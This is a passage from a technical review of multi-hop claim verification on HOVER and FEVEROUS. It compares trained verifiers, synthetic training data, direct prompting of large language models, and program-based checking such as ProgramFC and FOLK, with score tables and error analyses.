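| With earlier entailment training | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| With entailment training and extra examples | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.70 |

The extra examples are claims labeled "not enough information", which are rare in the training set. Aly and colleagues created them by taking claims whose evidence combined sentences with table cells and deleting a sentence or a whole table from that evidence.

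Nearly all of the rise from 0.53 to 0.70 comes from this one label, since the model was already good at telling supported claims from refuted ones. The first row seems to contain an error, because its three F1 scores average 0.60, not 0.53. If the three F1 scores are right, entailment training added about two points and the extra examples about eight. Entailment training therefore mattered much less here than for verifiers with only 20 examples.

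Clues in the wording matter less in FEVEROUS than in HOVER. A BERT model that saw only the claims reached 58% accuracy, while always answering "supported" gives 56%. The high scores for supported and refuted claims must therefore come mostly from reading the evidence. When the system had to find the evidence itself, its joint score on the test set was 18%.

Research teams also competed on FEVEROUS in an open shared task at a 2021 workshop. In *Heterogeneous Graph Reasoning for Fact Checking over Texts and Tables*, Gong, Xu and colleagues (2024) report that systems from that year handled tables in two main ways. Some converted them to sentences, as Aly and colleagues had done. Others added TAPAS, a language model built for tables, to read the cells. A later system, DCUF (2022), gives all the evidence to RoBERTa as sentences and to TAPAS as tables, then combines the results.

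Gong and colleagues propose a third design, HeterFC, which represents the evidence as a network of words. It links each word to its neighbors in the same sentence or cell, and to the same word in other pieces of evidence. If "Patten" appears in both a cell and a sentence from another article, information can pass between them. The model then weights each piece of evidence by its relevance to the claim and combines the result with RoBERTa's standard encoding of the full text. During training, it also learns to separate gold evidence from irrelevant passages.

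The more elaborate verifiers scored only slightly higher. Using the same retriever for every system, Gong and colleagues report a joint score on the test set of 34.8% for HeterFC, 34.0% for DCUF and 33.4% for a plain RoBERTa that reads all the evidence as one text. Replacing the retriever made a much larger difference. On the development set, HeterFC scored 37.1% with the newer retriever and 24.3% with the original one from Aly and colleagues. These results favor the simple verifier, because the more elaborate ones gain at most 1.4 points.

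HeterFC's label accuracy was 73.5% on the development set but 63.3% on the test set. The likely reason is that claims labeled "not enough information", which verifiers learn worst, are three times as common in the test set.

### Synthetic examples in place of annotators

The main objection to trained verifiers is their need for labelled data. Pan and colleagues point out that annotation takes time and money and can introduce bias, especially for complex claims. For HOVER, Jiang and colleagues paid workers up to 40 cents for each added hop, then paid others to label the resulting claims. A verifier for a new subject or kind of claim might need the same work again.

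Tang, Laban and Durrett avoid most of this cost by having larger models write the examples. In one of their two methods, GPT-3.5 splits a human-written claim into separate facts, and GPT-4 writes two sentences for each fact that support it only when read together. For example, if the fact is that a singer was 30 when her first album came out, one sentence could give her year of birth and the other the year of the album. GPT-4 then writes a document that contains all the sentences and supports the claim. It also writes versions that each leave out one sentence and usually don't support the claim. The second method starts from real documents and deletes sentences from them.

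A Flan-T5 model trained on 14,000 of these examples and 21,000 difficult ones from ANLI scored 74.7%, while the same base model scored 61.4% after training on all 163,000 ANLI examples. The much better result from a smaller training set is good evidence that choosing the right examples matters.

But the two sentences behind each fact are in the same document, and *MiniCheck* lists reasoning across several documents as future work. Seo and colleagues later tested a larger version, MiniCheck 7B. It performed well on most claims but fell behind larger models on HOVER and on CoverBench, a collection of complex claims about material such as financial tables.

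Their own verifier, ClearCheck (2025), uses training examples that span documents. Llama 3.1 405B, a very large open model, creates them from Wikipedia as follows:

1. It extracts a fact from an article. From the article on computers, it might take the fact that computers can execute programs.
2. It asks a question about that fact, such as what a computer program is.
3. It answers the question using another article, here the one on computer programs.
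4. After several rounds, it has a list of facts with a supporting document for each, and writes a statement that combines them.
5. To obtain unsupported examples, some of the documents are removed or details in the statement changed.

The chain is similar to one in HOVER, where each new article explains something in an earlier one. Seo and colleagues made 25,200 such examples, added 57,000 from ANLI, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the combined set. Training took about five hours on eight GPUs. The large model also supplied written reasoning for each example, and the small model learned both to answer directly and to reason first. This is a form of distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one.

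| Verifier | HOVER | CoverBench | All 14 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck 7B | 74.9 | 59.3 | 81.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on ANLI only | 75.6 | 58.5 | 81.1 |
| ClearCheck (8B) | 81.0 | 66.0 | 83.8 |

On HOVER, ClearCheck's macro-F1 score comes close to that of its teacher model, which is about 50 times larger and scored 81.6 with a few examples in its prompt. The best prompted model, o1, scored higher, at 85.3.

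The HOVER result comes from only about 280 claims, so a rise of 5.4 points amounts to about 15 more correct verdicts. That would be weak evidence by itself, but the gain on CoverBench is larger. An appendix to the paper gives somewhat different HOVER scores after label cleaning, but ClearCheck still scores higher than MiniCheck, at 84.3 to 76.8. Seo and colleagues do not separate their HOVER results by number of hops, so it is unclear how well the method handles claims that require many hops.

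### Explanations and newer verifiers

Another objection is that a trained verifier does not explain its labels. If BERT labels the Cameron claim as unsupported, a reader cannot tell whether the label was based on Nolan's birthplace or on the wording. *MiniCheck* acknowledges the same limitation.

ClearCheck can write out its reasoning before the verdict, so a person can see where it went wrong. Its overall score was 83.8 with or without the written reasoning, so the verdict may not rest on that explanation. The reasoning was useful in training. When Seo and colleagues trained the model on direct answers alone, it scored 80.9, no better than the model trained without the synthetic multi-hop examples. The gain therefore seems to depend on having both the new examples and the reasoning that goes with them.

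Synthetic data also makes the small model dependent on a larger one, whose mistakes can end up in the training set. Kabra, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning*, avoid this by using fixed rules to generate examples about fictional facts, then training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. The trained models improved significantly on real question-answering benchmarks, where the fictional facts were of no use. This suggests that they had learned to combine facts, which multi-hop claims also require, although the study did not test claim checking.

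*SAFE* (2026) uses a trained verifier to check each step as another model works through a multi-hop question, rather than to judge a finished claim. The verifier returns feedback on errors, such as a conclusion that the preceding steps do not support. Older verifiers also remain in use. *ReflectFact*, for example, includes among its HOVER baselines a DeBERTaV3 model trained on FEVER and four entailment datasets.

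## The case for asking a large language model directly

Llama 3.1 405B generated the training examples for ClearCheck, a small verifier that came close to it on HOVER. Anyone with access to the larger model could skip the training and prompt that model for the verdict. Supporters of direct prompting argue that a strong general model needs only the claim, the evidence and a few solved examples, without further training or separate modules for planning or checking. *Verifying the Verifiers*, which introduced ClearCheck, gives the best-documented version of this argument. It reports that the best prompted models beat ClearCheck and that earlier studies had often tested such models only without examples.

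### Prompts with and without examples

A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction, the evidence and the claim. For the Cameron claim, it would contain the passages on Cameron, *Interstellar* and Nolan, followed by a question about whether the claim is true. A few-shot prompt, the usual form of in-context learning, adds solved examples at the start. Pan and colleagues ended theirs with "True or False? The answer is:", so that the model's next word was its verdict.

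That format doesn't let the model work anything out in writing. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model writes the intermediate steps first: Nolan directed *Interstellar*, he was born in London, London is not in Canada, so the claim is false. Each step becomes part of the text the model uses to produce the next one. A prompt can elicit these steps with a phrase like "let us think step-by-step" or with examples that include written reasoning. In a variant called Self-Ask, the model writes questions and answers them before it gives a verdict.

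The worked examples in a prompt have to be correct. One example in Pan and colleagues' prompts checks the claim that the woman credited with the story of *Girl Crazy* is older than the director Ted Kotcheff. Its steps give 1879 as the birth year of the writer, Hampton Del Ruth, and 1931 as Kotcheff's, and the claim is then labeled false, even though these dates make Del Ruth older. The claim is presumably false because Del Ruth was a man, but that isn't in the steps. In the Self-Ask version, the answer given to "Is Del Ruth older?" is even "No". Examples like this teach a model to draw conclusions that contradict its own steps.

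Since 2024, developers have also trained models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, to reason at length before they answer. These models write the intermediate steps without a special prompt and can return to a step that looks wrong.

### The results of 2023

Early scores gave little reason to rely on a plain prompt. Pan and colleagues gave models the gold evidence for HOVER claims and measured their macro-F1. Codex, a model trained largely on program code, scored 70.6 on 2-hop claims, 66.5 on 3-hop claims and 63.5 on 4-hop claims, while FLAN-T5 scored 58.1 on the 4-hop claims. Codex beat all five verifiers trained on the same 20 examples, but BERT, trained on all of HOVER, had labelled 78.6% of the 4-hop claims correctly in 2020. A program of small checks run on FLAN-T5 also beat both plain prompts on the 4-hop claims, scoring 66.8.

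When Codex used retrieved paragraphs, its scores on HOVER fell to 65.1, 56.6 and 57.3 for two-, three- and four-hop claims. On FEVEROUS-S, its score fell from 89.8 to 62.6.

### Verdicts from memory alone

Pan and colleagues also tested prompts in the closed-book setting, mainly on InstructGPT, a model with 175 billion parameters. The scores are macro-F1.

| Model and prompt | 2-hop | 3-hop | 4-hop | FEVEROUS-S |
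|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, examples with answers only | 56.51 | 51.75 | 49.68 | 60.13 |
| InstructGPT, "step-by-step" without examples | 50.30 | 52.30 | 51.58 | 54.78 |
| InstructGPT, examples with reasoning | 57.20 | 53.66 | 51.83 | 61.05 |
| InstructGPT, Self-Ask | 51.54 | 51.47 | 52.45 | 56.82 |
| Codex, examples with answers only | 55.57 | 53.42 | 45.59 | 57.85 |

The HOVER scores are close to chance, so InstructGPT had learned little that helped it there. Examples with reasoning raised its scores by an average of 1.4 points over examples with answers only. (Pan and colleagues report 2.7 points, but that figure is the relative increase in percent.) Writing out the reasoning cannot do much for a model that lacks the facts. If it has not learned who directed a film, it may give the wrong name and reason correctly from there.

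Other closed-book scores from these years are similar. In *Explainable Claim Verification via Knowledge-Grounded Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Wang and Shu (2023) asked GPT-3.5 for verdicts without evidence and measured 57.1, 45.0 and 55.9 on HOVER claims with two, three and four hops. On FEVEROUS, the model scored 48.5 on numerical claims, 50.2 on multi-hop claims and 59.1 on claims that combine text and tables. The samples had only about 100 claims, so the dip at three hops is probably noise. Their chain-of-thought runs were not closed-book because they used answers from Google. Even with that help, the model scored only 54.0, 46.6 and 48.0 on HOVER, though it reached 60.9 on the multi-hop FEVEROUS claims. In *GraphCheck* (2025), direct prompting without evidence scored between 48.9 and 51.5 on HOVER.

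Newer open models appear to retain more facts from training. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* tests five models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Without evidence, they labelled 53% to 64% of HOVER claims and 61% to 64% of FEVEROUS claims correctly. The HOVER figures overstate their ability. The precision and recall for each label imply that only about 41% of the claims behind four of the five scores were supported, although HOVER's development set is evenly divided. A system that always answered "refuted" would therefore be right on about 59% of those claims. The macro-F1 scores, which range from 53 to 59, are a better measure.

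Gold evidence raised the accuracy of these models by 14 to 20 points on FEVEROUS, to between 76% and 82%. On HOVER it added only 1 to 10 points, and the best result was 65%. Similar models given gold evidence have scored above 70 on HOVER in other studies, so the low figures may come from how the evidence was presented. Their input was the marked sentences joined into one block, where a sentence from the article on Patrick Carpentier may refer to him only as "he".

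### Nine examples and stronger models

Seo and colleagues tested 12 models from 2024 and early 2025 on claims from 14 benchmarks, including a sample of 281 HOVER claims that remained after an audit of the labels. Every model received the documents for each claim. In the few-shot runs, every model also received the same nine solved examples, three for each of the labels "attributable", "not attributable" and "contradictory". Seo and colleagues took the example claims from ANLI and their own synthetic multi-hop data, not from HOVER. They had large models write the reasoning for the examples, then checked and corrected it.

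The paper gives two sets of HOVER scores, both in macro-F1:

| Model | Main results, nine examples | Appendix, no examples | Appendix, nine examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.3 | 84.6 | 87.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 81.6 | 77.6 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 79.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 78.3 | 78.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | not given | 78.2 | 85.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | not given | 82.9 | 83.1 |

The main results should match the last column but are 2.6 to 4.3 points lower. They are within 0.3 points of the appendix's scores for the sample before the label repair, so they probably use the old labels. With only 281 claims, sampling error also makes each score uncertain by about four points either way. The ranking of the models is therefore less certain than the general level of their scores.

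That level is high for models not trained specifically on HOVER, and the best scores are close to the 90% reached by human readers. Unlike the fully trained BERT, a prompted model also can't have learned clues from the wording of HOVER's training claims, unless its general training data included them.

All 12 models scored higher on HOVER with the nine examples than without them, by about four points on average according to the appendix. Across all 14 benchmarks, Seo and colleagues report that examples helped 12 of 13 models. They suspect that no instruction can cover all the borderline cases, while examples show a model how to judge them. Other results fit this explanation. GPT-4o accepted 83% of the claims that the audit had set aside for vague wording when it was given no examples, and 57% when it was given them. The particular examples mattered little, since four other sets chosen in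 the same way gave nearly the same overall scores for the four models tested.

In the most direct comparison, training a model to reason helped less than giving it examples. Seo and colleagues compared Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 32B with versions trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. On HOVER, the reasoning versions were ahead by 0.2 to 2.3 points, while the nine examples added 3.0 to 5.2 points to these four models. Among OpenAI's models, o1 led GPT-4o by 6.4 points without examples but by only 2.5 with them. Examples with written-out reasoning evidently lead a model to do part of what a reasoning model does unprompted.

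Smaller models still lose accuracy as the number of hops rises. In *ReflectFact*, which uses all 4,000 development claims and gold evidence, plain prompts gave these macro-F1 scores:

| Model | 2-hop | 3-hop | 4-hop | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.72 | 73.10 | 68.89 | 74.11 |
| Qwen3 | 76.09 | 74.48 | 59.74 | 71.48 |
| FLAN-T5 | 64.23 | 56.39 | 54.19 | 56.41 |

The same paper compares the plain GPT-4o-mini prompt with five multi-step systems that also run on GPT-4o-mini. Overall, two scored lower than the plain prompt and three scored higher, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. Adding steps can therefore still help a small model, but it can also make the verdicts worse. Without scores for each number of hops, it is unclear whether o1 also does worse on 4-hop claims.

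### Sixteen models with one search result

The January 2026 study *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* seems to contradict these results. It tested 16 models on 200 claims from HOVER and 200 from FEVEROUS. The most accurate, Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled 66.5% correctly. OpenAI's o3, a successor to o1, reached 65.0%, compared with 51.0% for GPT-4o and 34.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.

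The models had far less evidence to work with. Each claim went through three steps:

1. The model split the claim into sub-claims.
2. A program searched Google for the whole claim and returned only the title and snippet of the top result. The model used these to list facts that would help to check the claim.
3. The model wrote a justification and answered "Support" or "Refute".

A search for the full Cameron claim might return a page on *Interstellar*, whose snippet is unlikely to say where Nolan was born. There was no second search, so the model had to supply the birthplace from memory or do without it. In the last step, the model was instructed to reject a claim if any sub-claim was contradicted or unsupported. A model that followed this instruction and found nothing about Nolan's birthplace would have to answer "Refute", even if the claim were true.

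These scores resemble the closed-book results and should be grouped with them, and they are not a good measure of how well the models judge evidence. The set-up does not fully explain Claude Sonnet 4's score of 34.7%. Always answering "Refute" would be right for close to half of the claims if the sample has the usual balance of labels, so the lower score suggests a further fault in the model's answers or in how the researchers processed them. The ranking at the top is also uncertain, because each model judged only 200 to 245 claims, and different models received different ones.

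The study's main measure was pairwise comparison rather than accuracy. Four judge models compared the outputs of pairs of models at each step, about 13,000 times in all. They ranked o3 first overall, DeepSeek-R1 second with an accuracy of 55.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro only fourth. On 100 pairs that people also judged, the panel agreed with them 75% of the time. Evidently, models often give a good justification without a correct label, or the reverse, at least when the evidence is this thin.

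The researchers also took the 85 claims that every tested model had judged correctly and reversed their meaning. Average accuracy fell from 100% on the original claims to 68% on the reversed ones. Some of this drop would occur with any new set of claims, because a set selected for perfect results will include some lucky answers. But a model that had learned the facts behind a claim should usually judge its opposite correctly too.

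### Published scores lag behind the models

The published direct-prompting scores for HOVER and FEVEROUS come from models well behind the current ones. In January 2026, Sun and colleagues still had only Codex and FLAN-T5 in the in-context group of their main table. *Grounding Multi-Hop Reasoning in Structural Causal Models via Group Relative Policy Optimization* (May 2026) repeats GPT-3.5 results for some of the systems it compares. *ReflectFact* (August 2026) uses GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3 for its plain prompts, and those models date from 2024 and 2025. None of the direct-prompting scores on HOVER or FEVEROUS given above comes from a model released in 2026.

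Current models may therefore score higher than o1's 85 to 88, but beyond some point, disagreements over HOVER's own labels make further gains hard to interpret. The tables also don't show whether a multi-step method that helped GPT-4o-mini would help a current model.

Zhang and colleagues recently used HOVER for a harder task. They combined 7,248 HOVER claims with seven to nine articles each, some of them irrelevant, and asked an agent to find all 290 unsupported claims in the resulting collection of seven million tokens. That is far more text than a single prompt normally holds, so the simple method of pasting in the evidence and asking for a verdict does not apply.

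### The cost of each verdict

A large model costs much more per check than a small verifier, an objection Seo and colleagues accept. Falling prices weaken it but don't remove it, because small models also become cheaper to run.

A single prompt, though, takes less computation than the multi-step methods. Pan and colleagues' program-guided system took four to five times as long as asking FLAN-T5 directly. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) compared a single search followed by a verdict with several procedures that let the model search again. When the evidence was easy to find, these procedures made two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain in accuracy. The claims came from FEVER and from AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims, so the result may not hold for 4-hop claims.

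### Reasoning that does not match the verdict

A model's written reasoning may not explain its verdict. Pavlíček and colleagues describe a claim that Labor Day cannot honor the contributions of workers. The model had the right sentence in its input and concluded in its written reasoning that the claim was refuted, but it gave the verdict "supported". A program that checked the reply then found no supporting passage and changed the label to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

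Models also decline to give a verdict when they have the evidence they need. In the same study, a model with nine billion parameters received one set of search results per claim. The system wrongly returned "not enough information" for 34 supported or refuted claims, and in 33 of these cases the prompt contained the complete evidence. The model itself had declined to decide in 15 of those 33 cases, and the checking program had overturned a definite verdict in the other 18. Larger models, by contrast, tend to be overconfident and rarely choose "not enough information", according to *Veri-R1*.

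Supporters can reply that a BERT-type verifier offers no reasoning, while a prompt can require the model to name the passages it relied on, so that a person or a program can check them. This works only some of the time. *Veri-R1* reports that GPT-4o, when given sufficient evidence mixed with other sentences, chose both the right label and exactly the right evidence for about 70% of the claims. The test was strict, since one unnecessary sentence counted as a failure.

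### Evidence lost in a long prompt

Direct prompting also depends on the model using all the evidence, wherever it appears in the prompt. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* tests this by placing the gold evidence at 11 points in up to 16,384 tokens of irrelevant text from the Wikipedia article on llamas. Qwen2.5-7B judged 82% of FEVEROUS claims correctly when it saw only the evidence, but 52%, about the level of guessing, when the evidence was in the middle of the longest prompt. Qwen3-32B was much steadier, never falling below 70% on FEVEROUS. The weakness seems to shrink in better models. It hardly matters in the gold-evidence setting, where prompts are short, but matters more when a retriever returns ten paragraphs of which two are useful.

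### Memory in place of evidence

A model that reaches a correct verdict from memory may still be unable to check a claim about someone absent from its training data. Memory can also mislead a model when it conflicts with the evidence. As a safeguard, *ReflectFact* has the model answer each question with and without the evidence. If the two answers agree, the model must answer again and quote the passage that supports its answer. Removing this safeguard lowered the HOVER scores by 0.6 to 1.2 points.

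That small effect is somewhat reassuring, but HOVER is a poor test for the problem. Language models are trained on Wikipedia, so their memory and the evidence will usually agree. The older closed-book scores are more reassuring. Codex scored 45.6 on 4-hop claims from memory and 63.5 with gold evidence, so most of its performance above guessing must have come from the passages.

Newer models have more factual knowledge, but they still depend on evidence for many claims. *OpenFC* (2026) reports that, on a different test with three labels, GPT-5.4 had an accuracy of 44.1% without tools and 65.2% with them. Without tools, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both reached about 49%. Running each model with and without evidence on the same claims would show how much the evidence contributes. Seo and colleagues did not report this comparison for o1, so it is unknown how much of its HOVER score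 comes from memory.

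## The case for turning a claim into a program of small checks

With a direct prompt, one model has to work out which facts matter, find them in the evidence and combine them. Pan and colleagues divide this work in their system, ProgramFC. A large language model is given only the claim and writes a short program for checking it. Simpler tools then run the program line by line.

The argument for turning a claim into a program of small checks is that a reader can inspect every step and see where a check went wrong. Each step is a single question or a simple statement, so a small model can handle it. The large model that writes the programs needs only about 20 solved examples to learn how. The tools that carry out the steps can also be replaced, so the same program can run on gold evidence, search results or a model's memory.

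### Functions, arguments and variables

A reasoning program is a list of steps S₁, …, Sₙ. Each step has three parts:

Sᵢ = (fᵢ, Aᵢ, Vᵢ)

Here fᵢ is a function, Aᵢ is the argument it receives, and Vᵢ is the variable that stores its result. The argument can contain variables from earlier steps, which an interpreter replaces with their stored values before it calls the function. The last variable must be true or false, and its value is the verdict.

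ProgramFC has three functions:

- **Question** receives a question and returns an answer in words.
- **Verify** receives a simple statement and returns true or false.
- **Predict** receives a logical expression, in which AND, OR and NOT connect earlier results, and returns the verdict.

FLAN-T5 carries out both Question and Verify, with a different prompt for each. This is how the program for the claim about James Cameron and the director of *Interstellar* runs:

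| Line | Function | Argument | Variable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify | James Cameron was born in Canada | fact_1 | true |
| 2 | Question | Who is the director of the film Interstellar? | answer_1 | Christopher Nolan |
| 3 | Verify | {answer_1} was born in Canada | fact_2 | false |
| 4 | Predict | fact_1 and fact_2 | label | false |

When the interpreter reaches line 3, it replaces {answer_1} with Nolan's name, so FLAN-T5 only has to judge whether Christopher Nolan was born in Canada. The substitution also helps in the open-book setting, because the search can use his name. If the verdict is wrong, the stored results show whether the system misidentified the director, got a birthplace wrong or combined the results incorrectly.

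### How Codex learns to write programs

Codex writes the programs. Its prompt contains an instruction that names the three functions, followed by solved examples and the new claim. Codex samples words with some randomness, so it can write different programs for the same claim. Pan and colleagues have it write five, run them all and take the majority verdict, which makes one bad program less likely to decide the result.

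The 20 examples for HOVER are mostly short. The longest program has five lines, and nine of the 20 contain no Question step. Some are also poor templates. One program checks the claim that *Blackstar* is the David Bowie album recorded in secret. It verifies that Bowie released an album called *Blackstar* and that he recorded an album in secret, but not that these are the same album.

The last example is a version of the claim about Patrick Carpentier's car. Its program finds the model of car that Trevor Bayne drives and stores it in a variable. The final check then contains the phrase "the model of car Trevor Bayne drives" instead of using the stored answer, so FLAN-T5 has to work out the car model again.

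The paper's prompt for FEVEROUS-S has only 12 examples, two of which use the same claim. None of its programs contains a Question step. The programs split a long sentence into statements that FLAN-T5 can check in any order, so the FEVEROUS-S results probably show little about chains in which one answer leads to the next.

### Results with gold evidence

With gold evidence, ProgramFC had the highest macro-F1 in Pan and colleagues' comparison on everything except 2-hop claims, where DeBERTaV3-NLI scored higher. The table compares ProgramFC with the two models it uses, each prompted to give a verdict directly.

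| Method | 2-hop | 3-hop | 4-hop | FEVEROUS-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramFC, vote over five programs | 75.65 | 68.48 | 66.75 | 92.69 |
| ProgramFC, one program | 74.10 | 66.13 | 65.69 | 91.77 |
| FLAN-T5 alone | 73.69 | 65.66 | 58.08 | 90.81 |
| Codex alone | 70.63 | 66.46 | 63.49 | 89.77 |

The fairest test of the programs compares FLAN-T5 alone with FLAN-T5 running a single program, since neither uses a vote. The program adds less than half a point on 2-hop and 3-hop claims, one point on FEVEROUS-S and 7.6 points on 4-hop claims. Pan and colleagues report a 14.9% improvement on 4-hop claims, but this is a relative increase that includes the vote, equivalent to 8.7 points.

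This supports the view that programs help most when a claim needs many hops. But the much larger Codex wrote the programs that FLAN-T5 ran. Codex did better than FLAN-T5 on 4-hop claims even without a program, and using a single program scores only 2.2 points higher than prompting Codex directly. The combination still does better than either model alone, which is some evidence for dividing the work.

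ProgramFC still does much worse than the BERT verifier that Jiang and colleagues trained on all of HOVER, so its advantage is that it needs very little data. Programs also cannot supply missing facts. In the closed-book setting, ProgramFC scored between 52.9 and 54.3 on HOVER, not far above guessing.

### A small solver with a large planner

Pan and colleagues also varied the size of FLAN-T5 from 80 million to 11 billion parameters. Its scores fell sharply as the model got smaller, but much less when it used programs. On 4-hop claims, the 80-million-parameter model with programs did about as well as the 11-billion-parameter model without them.

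This is good evidence that each step is easier than the whole claim, but weaker evidence that a small model is enough. Without programs, FLAN-T5 was not far above guessing on 4-hop claims in the main comparison, so the small model was probably matching a poor result. The paper is inconsistent about which size of FLAN-T5 it used in that comparison. Codex, which is not counted in the 80 million parameters, also has to write a new program for every claim.

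### An audit of 300 wrong verdicts

To find out why ProgramFC fails, Pan and colleagues had annotators examine the programs for 100 wrongly judged claims at each number of hops. The figures are percentages of the failures.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | 2-hop | 3-hop | 4-hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong or missing argument or variable | 8 | 20 | 18 |
| Wrong structure | 19 | 13 | 57 |
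| Missing, redundant or wrong function call | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Correct program, but a step gave a wrong result | 71 | 62 | 23 |

Codex always wrote programs that could run, but many did not check what the claim said. Faulty programs account for 29% of the failures on 2-hop claims and 77% on 4-hop claims. A better question-answering model would therefore help most on short claims, but the main problem on long claims is the program. The short examples in the prompt may partly explain why programs for long claims are so often faulty.

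These are shares of the failures, not of all programs. If the macro-F1 scores are close to accuracy, ProgramFC misjudged about 24% of 2-hop claims and 33% of 4-hop claims. Faulty programs would then explain wrong verdicts on roughly 7% of all 2-hop claims and 26% of all 4-hop claims. The share of programs that are faulty is probably higher, because with only two labels a faulty program can still give the right verdict by chance.

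A correct program can also reach the wrong verdict, and more checks make this more likely. Suppose a true claim has three parts and FLAN-T5 judges each correctly 90% of the time. A single mistake makes the program label the claim false, so if the errors are independent, it reaches the right verdict only about 73% of the time (0.9³).

### The Emery error

One of the faulty programs concerns a ghost town called Emery. According to the 4-hop claim, Emery is in the same state as the Edison Local School District and near the city that lies close to the Ohio Turnpike, a highway. Codex wrote a program with eight lines:

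1. Ask which state Emery is in.
2. Ask which state the school district is in.
3. Verify that the two states are the same.
4. Verify that Emery is a ghost town.
5. Ask which city is near Emery.
6. Ask which city lies close to the Ohio Turnpike.
7. Verify that the city from line 5 is near the city from line 6.
8. Combine the results of lines 3, 4 and 7 with AND.

Line 7 is wrong. It should check whether Emery itself is near the city from line 6, which would make line 5 unnecessary. If the claim is true, lines 5 and 6 may well return the same city. FLAN-T5 then has to check whether a city is near itself, and if it outputs "no", the program labels a true claim false. The program can also label a false claim true, because Emery could be near one city, and that city near a second, while Emery is far from the second.

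*Reasoning-CV* (2025) notes that, in general, splitting a claim incorrectly can lead to a wrong verdict even if every part is checked perfectly. The Emery program also shows the method's main advantage, since a careful reader can find the mistake without knowing anything about Ohio.

Other faulty programs are simpler. For the claim that *Bitter Jester* and *The Future of Food* are not both documentaries about food, Codex joined the two checks with AND and left out the NOT, so correct checks always produce the wrong verdict. For a claim about the composer Richard Strauss, it wrote a single Verify step that repeated the entire claim.

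Correcting a program is not always easy for people either. One claim describes a bluegrass album that inspired a musical in which Carmen Cusack originated a character. Pan and colleagues' corrected program mistakenly checks whether the album's producer had this character, instead of checking the musical.

### The cost of running programs

ProgramFC takes four to five times as long to run as FLAN-T5 alone because it calls Codex to write the program and then FLAN-T5 for every Question and Verify step. Long claims therefore take longer than short ones, and extra programs for the vote add more time. The programs allow a model that needs less compute to handle the individual steps, but in Pan and colleagues' comparison the total running time was still higher.

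### FOLK and logical predicates

Wang and Shu use a different notation. Their system, FOLK (2023), has a language model write the claim as a set of predicates, which are short expressions that state a relation between things. The name refers to first-order logic, a formal language for such statements. FOLK treats the claim C as a conjunction, which means that all the predicates must be true:

C = p₁ ∧ p₂ ∧ … ∧ pₙ

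The symbol ∧ means "and". If any predicate is false, FOLK labels the claim as refuted, or as not supported in HOVER's terms.

The model first writes the predicates and a set of follow-up questions. A program then sends each question to Google and takes the top result as the answer. Finally, the model judges each predicate against these answers, gives a verdict and writes an explanation. The prompts contain only four to six examples, and the system needs no annotated evidence.

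One HOVER claim states that Lubabalo Kondlo won silver at the 2012 SportAccord World Mind Games and that these games were inaugurated in Beijing in July 2011. FOLK checks it with two predicates:

| Predicate | Answer from the search | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Won(Lubabalo Kondlo, a silver medal) | He won silver at the games in 2012 | true |
| Inaugurated(the 2012 SportAccord World Mind Games, July 2011, Beijing) | The inauguration was in December 2011 | false |

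The conjunction is false, so FOLK correctly labels the claim as not supported. But its explanation gives the date as December 2012, which contradicts the search result. A fluent summary written after the verdict can introduce an error, so a reader is safer checking the judgements on the individual predicates.

Wang and Shu ran FOLK and ProgramFC on GPT-3.5 and had both find their own evidence. ProgramFC used one program per claim. The scores are macro-F1.

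| Claims | ProgramFC | FOLK, main results | FOLK, search of the whole web |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOVER, 2-hop | 71.00 | 66.26 | 62.60 |
| HOVER, 3-hop | 51.04 | 54.80 | 50.88 |
| HOVER, 4-hop | 52.92 | 60.35 | 54.66 |
| FEVEROUS, numerical | 54.78 | 59.49 | not given |
| FEVEROUS, multi-hop | 59.84 | 67.01 | not given |
| FEVEROUS, text and tables | 51.69 | 63.42 | not given |

Wang and Shu conclude that predicates work better than programs as claims become more complex, but the main HOVER results come from searches limited to Wikipedia. When FOLK searched the whole web, it trailed ProgramFC on 2-hop claims, matched it on 3-hop claims and beat it by less than two points on 4-hop claims. The samples were also small. Sun and colleagues later reran both methods on a shared base model.

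Wang and Shu also tested the predicates more directly. They put the search answers FOLK had used into a chain-of-thought prompt, which scored 44.57 on 4-hop claims, compared with FOLK's 60.35. The predicates therefore seem to help the model reach a verdict as well as find the right questions. But 44.57 is worse than guessing, which suggests that the model favored one label under the chain-of-thought prompt, so part of the gap may come from a poor baseline.

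FOLK's explanations also ranked higher on average than those from chain-of-thought prompting and Self-Ask when three annotators compared them for coverage, soundness and readability on 30 FEVEROUS claims. Checking 100 claims with FOLK cost about $20 at 2023 prices, which Wang and Shu acknowledge is far more than a trained verifier costs.

### A step that depends on an earlier answer

The most important difference between the two notations is how they handle a person or thing that the claim does not name. ProgramFC finds Nolan's name, stores it in a variable and inserts it into the next step. FOLK has no such variable and writes all its questions before it has any answers.

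A worked example in FOLK's prompt shows how it handles a person the claim describes but doesn't name. The claim is that the writer of the song "Girl Talk" and the singer Park So-yeon have both been members of a girl group. Two of the predicates are Write(the writer, the song Girl Talk) and Member(the writer, a girl group), where "the writer" is a placeholder. The model replaces it with the name Tionne Watkins only at the end, when it judges the predicates. The search about the girl group therefore has to use the description "the writer of the song Girl Talk" instead of her name.

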